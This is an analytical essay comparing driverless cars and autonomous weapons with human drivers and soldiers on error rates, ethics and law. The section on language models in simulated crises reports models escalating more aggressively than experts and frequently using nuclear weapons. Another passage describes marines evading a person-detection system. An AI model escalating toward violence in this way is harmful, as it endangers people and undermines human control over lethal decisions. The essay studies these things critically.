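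In other words, at least 18% of Waymo's miles have to replace human driving. If half its miles are empty, that becomes about 36% of its passenger miles. Waymo is probably well above this threshold, because many of its passengers would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi, but a fleet that drew most of its customers from buses and trains might not be. Waymo cites studies in which shared driverless cars reduce total travel. Sparrow and Howard expect fewer cars, each on the road for more hours a day. Extra travel also has benefits. A blind person who can now get to work alone adds miles and a little risk, but most people would think that worthwhile.

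### Should people still be allowed to drive?

Sparrow and Howard, two philosophers at Monash University in Australia, think human driving should be illegal once machines can drive more safely. They argue that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. Society tolerates the danger of driving because people need to travel, but it forbids drunk driving because the extra danger is unnecessary. Once a machine can make the same trip with less risk to others, the extra danger of a human driver is unnecessary too, and they write that human drivers will then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots".

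A driver at the usual American alcohol limit is about 4 times as likely to crash as a sober one. The average driver in Waymo's cities has about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo. These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers crashes of every kind, while the second covers only injury crashes and includes those that weren't the driver's fault. A careful driver also compares better with Waymo than the average driver does. Even so, anyone who thinks a fourfold increase in risk justifies banning drunk driving has to explain why a similar increase doesn't justify banning human driving.

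One explanation is that a ban on human driving would take away much more freedom than a ban on drunk driving. A drunk driver can take a taxi tonight and drive tomorrow, while a ban on human driving would stop people from driving for good. The law also doesn't usually require people to do things in the safest way. Speed limiters would save many lives, but few countries have forced drivers to obey them. Sparrow and Howard reply that people see a limiter as a restriction but will see a driverless car as an improvement. They may be right about public opinion, but that doesn't show that the moral cases differ. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving called a legal duty to use fully automated transport ethically questionable if it meant submitting to technological imperatives.

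Access is a more practical problem. The average American car was 11.4 years old when Sparrow and Howard wrote, so a sudden ban would fall hardest on people who can't afford a new one. The argument also doesn't yet apply to a farmer in snowy Minnesota, because no machine has a safer record on his roads. Sparrow and Howard accept that a full ban would be politically impossible for years. They expect governments either to require that new cars have no manual option or to ban manual driving in cars that can drive themselves. Insurers might discourage manual driving before governments do, by charging more to people who want to keep driving themselves.

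Sparrow and Howard also recognise that many people enjoy driving and express themselves through it. But enjoyment is a weak reason to endanger a pedestrian, and people who love driving could do it on a private track, as people who love shooting go to a range.

The argument is strongest when a safer alternative is available and the person is an unusually dangerous driver. Courts sometimes hesitate to take away a licence because the driver would lose his job. That reason would be much weaker if he could get to work in a driverless taxi. Taking licences from dangerous drivers is a much smaller step than banning everyone from driving, but it follows from the same principle.

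### How much safer does the public want the cars to be?

Few people say they would accept the 10% standard for themselves. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans about taking a ride from Uber or Lyft. They asked half how safe a driverless car would have to be, and the other half how safe a human driver would have to be. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents.

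The median respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted driverless cars to be safer. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many of these people must be wrong.

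You can be right to think you are safer than *average*, however, because drunk drivers raise the average death rate. A car 10% safer than average would have 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, against the earlier rough estimate of 0.78 for sober drivers. A sober driver might be worse off in it, and would need a car about 29% safer than average to match their current risk. It is reasonable for most people to turn down the 10% car, though it is generally unreasonable to believe that your own driving would prevent two-thirds of accidents.

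Sparrow and Howard describe a moral disagreement about when to introduce driverless cars. Someone who cares only about total harm would introduce them as soon as they beat the average driver, while someone who thinks each person's safety matters separately might wait until they beat most drivers, so that nobody has to accept more danger for other people's benefit. Sparrow and Howard expect the technology to move quickly from the first standard to the second, and an 82% reduction suggests that Waymo may already have done so on the streets where it operates.

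Overconfidence doesn't seem to fully explain why people want driverless cars to be so safe. In an experiment with 1,925 online workers, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that people tend to overrate themselves. Those workers then lowered their ranking of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and became willing to ride with less safe human drivers, but the level of safety they wanted from driverless cars didn't change. On average, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. A passenger isn't steering in either case, so a wish to stay in control can't easily explain the difference.

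In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent showed some people in China and South Korea a range of death rates from human driving, showed others the same rates from self-driving cars, and asked which they could accept. They compared the two groups' answers to estimate how many times safer self-driving cars must be, rather than asking people for a multiple directly. In South Korea, half of the first group accepted about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, while half of the second accepted only 0.22 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5. Across different levels of acceptance, the average ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

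Being four to five times as safe means causing 75–80% fewer deaths. Waymo's record would meet that standard for injuries, but Waymo has driven too few miles to show the same for deaths. People seem to tolerate more risk than they say they would, however. South Korea's road death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, more than eight times what half of the respondents said they could accept from human drivers, yet South Koreans kept driving. Shariff and colleagues caution that their respondents were judging a hypothetical future, and that passengers often become comfortable soon after getting into a driverless car.

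Liu and colleagues attributed much of the difference to trust. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car that was exactly as safe as the average driver. The students trusted the self-driving car less, and their lower trust explained their lower acceptance of the risk better than fear did. This statistical link can't prove that distrust was the cause, but it is consistent with the American experiment.

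Distrust of this kind can be reasonable. Nobody knows a new machine's death rate as precisely as the human one, and a fault in shared software could make that rate much higher next year. Pedestrians also didn't choose to take the risk, while the company profits from it. These reasons justify a safety margin, but it should shrink as evidence builds up, because delay also leads to injuries. Requiring a fleet to be five times as safe as Waymo's human benchmark would keep one that is three times as safe off the road, resulting in about 250 more injury crashes for every 100 million miles that people drove in its place.

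Betrayal aversion, psychologists' term for the special dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect you, is a clearer sign of bias. In one experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid that very small chance of harm.

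### Who dies instead?

Driverless cars will also kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose they cut a region's road deaths from 100 a year to 40. Of the 40 people who still die, 30 would have died anyway and 10 are killed by mistakes that a human driver wouldn't have made. The cars have saved 70 people and killed 10 others, for a net gain of 60 lives.

Whether the 10 have been treated unfairly depends partly on who they are.

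| | Before | After, if everyone's risk falls | After, if risk shifts to pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars killed | 80 | 32 | 12 |
| Pedestrians killed | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Total killed | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| New victims | | 8 in cars, 2 pedestrians | 10 pedestrians |

If the cars lower everyone's risk, each person in the region has good reason to want them beforehand, including the 10 who turn out to be unlucky. Most safety measures are like this. Early airbags killed some small children and short drivers who would have survived without them, but they saved far more people, and engineers redesigned them to do less harm. In the last column, pedestrians face 40% more danger so that people in cars can be safer. The pedestrians could reasonably object even though the total is the same.

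An average can hide a shift like this, so regulators should look at the results for each group. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are each more than 80% below its benchmarks, which is reassuring, but smaller groups could still be worse off. If a car had trouble recognising wheelchairs, for example, wheelchair users might be in more danger even though the figure for all pedestrians improved.

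How the new victims died also matters. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, argues that a good average safety record doesn't excuse negligent driving. A bus driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't defend himself by pointing to 20 years without a crash. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have proposed that courts hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer liable for any breach.

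If a company's cars kill 10 people but prevent 70 other deaths, making the company pay the families of the 10 gives it a reason to look for the fault, which it has the best chance of finding. Punishing the company could discourage it from preventing more deaths. That is a good objection to taking every car off the road after one bad crash, but a much weaker objection to making the company pay, because its cars can keep driving and saving lives.

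### What the law requires, and who pays

Germany's ethics commission gave the simplest standard in 2017. It said authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks". Shariff and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify how much less. The standard is also hard to apply before launch, because test cars would have to drive such long distances. According to a University of York analysis, developers would also have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the system. The commission didn't rely on the balance of risks alone, and Germany's 2021 law mostly sets technical conditions. The cars may operate only in approved areas, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch them off remotely.

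Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard. It requires the government to write safety principles under which driverless cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer overall. A car that was only safer than the average driver, with drunk drivers included in that average, could pass the German test and fail the British one. "Careful and competent" is also close to the test British courts use for human drivers, so it covers how a car behaves as well as how often it crashes. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

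The United States has no equivalent national test. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA doesn't approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. The agency can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, without showing that the car drives worse than a person. States decide who may operate on their roads. California requires permits, and its ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows that a regulator may act on particular dangerous behaviour despite a good overall crash record.

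The countries also differ in who is liable after a crash.

| | Driving offences | Paying an injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Depends on the duty broken; the vehicle's keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer each have their own | The keeper, without proof of fault, through compulsory insurance |
| Britain | The company authorised to put the system on the road faces penalties; a person in the driving seat is immune from most driving offences while the car drives itself | The insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was responsible |
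| United States | Varies by state; Texas treats the owner of the automated system as the operator | Varies by state; usually whoever was negligent or made a defective product |

These rules affect how safe companies make their cars. RAND warned in 2016 that if the law demands only that a car be as good as a person, manufacturers may build it to be no better. A company that pays for every crash its software causes has a reason to keep improving the software after its cars meet that standard. German and British law also spare victims most of the work of proving a claim. A cyclist hit by a driverless car in Munich can claim from the keeper's insurer without showing what went wrong in the software. In an American city, if the company disputes the claim, she may have to prove that the company was careless or that the system was defective, and most of the evidence will be on the company's computers.

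## Would autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Nobody knows, because armies don't publish how often autonomous weapons fire or whom they hit. The argument that machines could do better than soldiers is serious, and investigations of past disasters support part of it, because they found that people under stress had misread accurate data. But most military systems with a public record automate only part of an attack, and their record is mixed. None of this evidence shows that a machine would be better overall at choosing whom to attack.

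### Arkin's case

The best-known argument for autonomous weapons comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, published in 2010. He expects machines to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who someone is. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. A robot working alongside soldiers could report any abuses it observed.

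His best point is probably the one about self-protection. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see whether an approaching driver is a bomber may be killed, while an army that lets a robot wait risks only the robot. The advantage shrinks if the robot is guarding people, because waiting then puts lives at risk, as it does with a soldier.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006.

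| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

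About 10% of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels.

These answers are disturbing, but they don't measure how often soldiers attack the wrong person. Wood (2007) explains in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that "mistreatment" meant stealing, damaging property needlessly, or hitting or kicking someone. The 10% is a share of troops, and there is no count of their encounters with civilians. Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, said that troops with hostile thoughts weren't acting on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreating civilians. But she credited good leadership with restraining the rest, and better leadership would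 be a way to reduce abuse without robots.

Arkin also repeats a claim by the army historian S.L.A. Marshall that only 15% of American soldiers in one set of Second World War interviews had fired at the enemy. Later historians have doubted that Marshall ever collected such figures. If Marshall was right, the finding also counts against Arkin, because soldiers who are reluctant to kill must sometimes spare people who should be spared, and a robot wouldn't have that reluctance.

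### How the ethical governor would check a strike

Arkin proposed to put the law of war into software. With a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office, according to Communications of the ACM, he and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor". This is a program that sits between the part of a robot that decides to fire and the weapon itself. A person must first have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then makes five checks:

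1. **Identification.** The robot's sensors classify the target, for example as a combatant, with a degree of certainty. If this falls below a threshold that commanders set before the mission, the robot doesn't fire, though it may move to get a better view.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor looks for any rule that forbids the strike, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. A single violation blocks it.
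3. **Orders.** It checks that the rules for this mission actually require an attack on such a target. If they don't, the robot moves on.
4. **Choice of weapon.** It starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release positions, discarding any that break a prohibition. It estimates the deaths and damage from each of the others and picks the one with the least.
5. **Proportionality.** It compares that harm with the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1 it allows no collateral damage, and at level 5 it allows even a high amount. If the harm is too great it tries a less effective weapon, and if none will do, it blocks the strike.

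The team tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a target point where a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

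The governor can only be as good as the identification it receives. In the simulation, the drone already knew that the soldiers were soldiers, and the designers acknowledged that accurate identification in real combat was a major assumption. Suppose software correctly marks 99% of fighters and wrongly marks 2% of civilians as fighters. Its performance then depends heavily on where an army uses it:

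| Of every 100 people | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians as a share of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line: 90 fighters, 10 civilians | 89.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Town: 1 fighter, 99 civilians | 0.99 | 1.98 | 67% |

Nearly everyone the software marks on the front line is a fighter, while in the town the same software marks two civilians for every fighter. Commanders could raise the threshold in the town, but to set it correctly they would need to know roughly how many fighters were there.

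### The Vincennes: accurate data, wrong reports

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) compared the ship's recordings with what the crew had reported or remembered.

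| | Ship's recordings | Several crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at about the time of firing | 12,950 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A type that all aircraft can send | A type linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

Investigators explained some of the errors. An operator had left his equipment set to pick up signals from near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the military signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The altitude of 7,800 feet was real, but the airliner reached it only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The crew member who kept announcing a descent had a display that showed the airliner climbing. The investigators thought he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. The officer who passed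 his reports to the captain didn't check his own screen.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The investigators judged his decision prudent given what his crew told him and found no culpable conduct. They held Iran partly responsible for letting the airliner fly near a battle. They also concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

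That conclusion is good evidence for Arkin, who uses the case himself. But Aegis measured only the aircraft's position and speed, so it couldn't tell an airliner from a fighter. The captain also had reasons to fire that didn't depend on the false reports. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for his ship and didn't answer warnings. A machine with rules based on those facts might have fired too. The commander of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, decided that the same aircraft wasn't a threat. A better display might also have helped, since the large screens on the captain's ship didn't show altitude.

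### Kabul: a mistake made without personal danger

The American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, is a harder case for Arkin. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members. A team in Qatar followed a white Toyota for eight hours, believing it belonged to another bomber, and then fired on it. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

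Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a 45-day review of the strike and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found no violation of the law and no negligence. CBS News reported that the drone's video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed at the time. The general noted that he had weeks to study the data, while the team had hours.

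The US military's Central Command had also begun an investigation. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 redacted pages that the newspaper obtained through a lawsuit. According to Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*, the pages show that analysts mistook a package in the car for explosives, and that within three hours of the strike they believed it had killed at least three children. Officials were still saying publicly that they had no indications of civilian deaths.

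The car posed no danger to the team in Qatar, so they could have waited without risking their own lives. They were afraid for the people at the airport, and a robot ordered to protect the airport would have faced the same choice. Software might well have spotted the child, but it would have started from the same intelligence about a white Toyota, and it would have had to work out that the driver was an aid worker doing an ordinary day's driving.

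### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system is the closest thing to an autonomous weapon with a combat record that outsiders can examine. It can fire automatically or with its crew's approval, and CNAS (2017) describes it as one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A third battery tracked an American F-16 by mistake, and the F-16 bombed a radar in response, as Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports.

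The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18% of engagements. This matches two aircraft out of 11 targets, if Patriots also shot down nine Iraqi missiles. With so few engagements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. As with crashes, the rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that war, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The 18% is more useful for judging how far to trust a Patriot once it has fired, while the rate per flight is closer to the risk a pilot faced.

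Neither figure has a good human benchmark, but people do make this kind of mistake. In 1994, two American fighter pilots flew past two American helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, called the Patriot system a "substantial success" against missiles but found that batteries had operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review. It wanted crews to have a greater role in choosing targets. It also faulted poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reported.

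Giving the crew a greater role may not be enough to prevent mistakes. A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew made the final decision, but they had little information beyond the software's mistaken classification.

### Petrov's false alarm

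On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the warning system was new and that ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. He was right, though he later put the odds at about 50–50. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames.

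Petrov had independent reasons to doubt the machine, which the Patriot crew mostly lacked. That explains the difference between the two cases better than courage or instinct does, and it suggests that supervisors need their own sources of information as well as the power to overrule the machine. But his story is weak evidence of how often people make the right call, since we remember it because he did. Another officer on duty that night might have passed the warning on, leaving Soviet leaders with only minutes to make the final decision.

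### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender had scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six intelligence officers who had reportedly used it told him that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 men as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. After that, the officers said, the army allowed them to treat Lavender's list almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

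At that speed, one officer could check 180 names in an hour and the entire list in about 206 hours. A person still approved each strike, so Lavender wasn't an autonomous weapon. But an officer who checks only the target's sex can't catch most of the mistakes that Abraham's sources described, such as flagging a man who shared a militant's name or had been given the militant's old phone.

If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men on the list had little or no connection to Hamas. The 10% estimate comes from anonymous officers, who were comparing the list with their own army's intelligence, and it doesn't count bystanders. The officers said the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under that rule, ten strikes could hit one wrongly listed man and kill up to 200 bystanders, so most of the possible harm would have remained even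 if the list had been perfect.

The Israeli military denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target complies with international law and the military's own directives. Outsiders can't determine which account is right without access to the records.

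One of the officers made Arkin's argument from experience. He said that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. An army can use such a system to spare civilians, but his colleagues said the Israeli army used it to approve strikes faster.

### Drones that finish their own attack

In Ukraine, software called terminal guidance now steers some small attack drones over the last part of their flight. Normally a pilot flies the drone by video all the way to the target, but jamming often cuts the link just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and locks on to it. If the link then fails, the drone compares each new camera image with the last one and keeps steering towards the same object.

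Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. Her estimate doesn't come from a controlled comparison, and drone makers benefit from high figures, but the mechanism is simple and a large gain is plausible.

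However, success here means hitting whatever the pilot chose. Suppose that pilots wrongly choose a civilian vehicle 5% of the time, and that they launch 100 drones:

| | Drones that hit | Military targets hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted all the way, 15% success | 15 | 14.25 | 0.75 |
| With terminal guidance, 75% success | 75 | 71.25 | 3.75 |

The drones hit five times as many military targets and five times as many civilian vehicles, so the share of mistakes doesn't change. An army that stopped after destroying the same number of military targets would hit no more civilian vehicles than before, and fewer of its drones would crash in random places. But once the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack if a family walks up to the vehicle or the soldiers inside surrender.

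Accurate weapons also help people who mean to kill civilians. In May 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in Kherson province, killing almost 150 people in under a year. The pilots could see their victims on live video. Arkin could fairly cite this as evidence of how badly people behave, but his governor wouldn't have prevented it, because an army that wants to attack civilians won't install one.

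### Language models in simulated crises

Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how machines and experts decide whether to escalate a conflict in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI's language models simulated teams facing the same choices.

The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on the model and on whether the researchers asked it for a decision directly or had it write a discussion between team members first. Those discussions were unrealistically polite. Telling a model that the players were all pacifists, or all "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference to its choices, so the simulations poorly reflected how real teams vary.

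Newer models don't obviously show more restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Payne had no human players for comparison, and players of any kind may be more likely to use nuclear weapons when a game offers them as a move.

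Even the study with experts measured only whether models behave like experts. It can't show whether the models or the experts made fewer mistakes, because nobody knows what the right decisions were. A model that was less aggressive than the experts might have prevented a war, or encouraged the other side to start one. These were also decisions for presidents and their advisers rather than soldiers, and a model that is reckless with nuclear weapons in a game might still be good at recognising a tank.

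### Why the road method doesn't carry over

There is no public data on autonomous weapons comparable to Waymo's mileage records, and even for strikes that people order, the number of mistakes is disputed. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated the sites of airstrikes in northern Iraq by the American-led coalition against the Islamic State. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, while the coalition's figures implied one in 157.

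These two human benchmarks differ by a factor of 31, whereas correcting the police count of injury crashes for under-reporting multiplies it by only about 1.5. An autonomous weapon that killed civilians in 5% of its strikes would look nearly eight times as dangerous as people by the coalition's count, but only a quarter as dangerous by the journalists'. The gap is too large to ignore, even though Khan and Gopal studied only a few areas and their figure may not hold for the whole campaign.

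Investigators often can't agree on who was a civilian, either, whereas a crash report can usually establish whether someone broke a leg. A dead man in ordinary clothes may have been a fighter, a cook for fighters or a neighbour, and the army that killed him may hold the only intelligence file on him. In Kabul, American officials changed their account only after journalists interviewed the family and examined video of the driver's day.

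Enemies will also try to fool the machine. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight American marines tried to approach a system trained to detect people. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, though any sentry would have noticed a moving box. In war, the more dangerous trick would be to make a machine attack the wrong people, for instance by copying the signal it uses to identify fighters.

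Conditions also change faster in war than on the road. Armies move from open country into towns, where the share of civilians is different, and both sides keep changing their vehicles, uniforms and jamming. A weapon's record from the spring may be a poor guide to its performance in the autumn, especially if the enemy has captured one and been able to study it.

Proportionality requires a commander to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage. More data can't settle that judgment, because people disagree about how to weigh the two. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give them the same relative values. Arkin's governor weighs them using a table that his team described as purely hypothetical. The limit of 15 or 20 civilians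 that Abraham's sources reported served the same purpose. Software could apply the table or the limit without error, so counting its errors wouldn't show whether the killing was excessive.

### What data would permit a comparison?

A fair comparison is still possible for narrower questions, such as whether a machine or a soldier more often mistakes a civilian for a fighter. A war in which armies use thousands of drones would provide enough cases. If soldiers attacked a civilian by mistake in 5% of engagements and machines did so in 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 engagements by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

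To compare autonomous weapons with soldiers, researchers would need a record of every engagement, with the sensor data, the software version, and what the machine and the people each decided. It would have to include decisions not to fire, because a weapon that never fires would make no mistaken attacks but would be useless. The machines and soldiers would also need similar missions. If commanders send machines to the front line and soldiers into towns, the machines will look better because there are usually fewer civilians at the front. And someone outside the army would have to establish who died, ideally without knowing whether a person or a machine had chosen the target.

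An army could learn a good deal without letting a machine fire. It could run the software silently while soldiers make the decisions, as the Spanish breast-screening trial did with radiologists, and examine the cases where they disagreed. As with defendants whom judges keep in jail, some answers would stay unknown, because nobody may ever find out whether a man the soldiers let go was a fighter. Staged exercises would help, since the organisers know who is playing a civilian and can pay the other side to cheat.

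Ukraine already collects some of the data needed for this comparison. Its drone units upload video of their strikes, and the government checks the footage and awards points for confirmed hits on Russian soldiers and vehicles. Units can spend the points on new equipment, but they have no reason to upload strikes that hit anyone else.

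## If a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers, should it decide whom to kill?

Suppose an army did keep full records of its attacks, and they showed that soldiers wrongfully killed six people in every 100 attacks, while an autonomous weapon on the same missions wrongfully killed two. These hypothetical figures exclude bystander deaths that the law of war permits. The army now has to decide whether to let the weapon choose its own targets.

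### The case for using it

If the army is going to attack anyway, it should do so in the way that kills the fewest innocent people, unless there is a good reason not to. Sending the weapon instead of soldiers saves four people in every 100 attacks, so anyone who would still send soldiers has to explain what matters more than those four lives.

The choice also affects soldiers. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that commanders must not expose soldiers to potentially lethal risk when a safer and equally just means would achieve the same good. Fewer people would also suffer the psychological harm of deciding who lives and dies, and fewer young adults would carry the guilt for a nation's wars. These benefits don't guarantee that civilians would be safer. If a weapon protected an army's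 soldiers but killed more civilians than they would have, Strawser's principle wouldn't justify using it.

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends autonomous weapons, but not only by counting deaths. Simpson and Müller accept that a policy can save lives overall and still be unfair to the people it endangers. To show this, they imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and compare several ways of reducing the danger.

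| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Cut everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Cut risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk kills fewer people than the equal cut, but one million people face five times their original danger so that everyone else can be safer. Those million could reasonably object. Under the unequal cut, some people gain more than others but nobody loses. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could work this way. The attacking country's soldiers would leave the battlefield, so their risk would disappear, and civilians on the other side would face less risk than they would from soldiers.

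That is true only if the weapons really do lower the civilians' risk. Let $r_1$ be a civilian's risk of wrongful death from an all-human force, and $r_2$ the risk from a force that includes the weapons. Simpson and Müller require that

$$r_2 < r_1$$

and also that $r_2$ be as low as the technology allows. A weapon with two wrongful deaths per 100 attacks would meet the first condition, but it would fail the second if engineers could feasibly reduce the number to one. Simpson and Müller regard both conditions as necessary, but not as a complete justification.

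They borrow the idea of an acceptable failure rate from engineering. A "tolerance level" is the reliability a system ought to have, given its value, the consequences of failure and who bears them. A bridge needn't withstand a once-in-300-years flood if the extra strength would use up money needed elsewhere. For some products, a single failure reveals very little. If regulators accept that a malaria drug will cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug is substandard. By the same reasoning, one wrongful death wouldn't show that a weapon was substandard.

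Robert Sparrow and Howard argued that people should stop driving once machines are safer, but Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he grants that machines may eventually identify targets more reliably than people in restricted settings, such as combat against tanks, ships or aircraft. But he thinks that doing better than soldiers may be the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three, because we expect him not to kill civilians negligently at all.

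That is right about the soldier, who could have been more careful. But the officer who decides whether to send a platoon or a machine knows that either will make mistakes. Demanding perfection would rule out both, and if he is going to send one, it's hard to see why the expected number of mistakes wouldn't matter.

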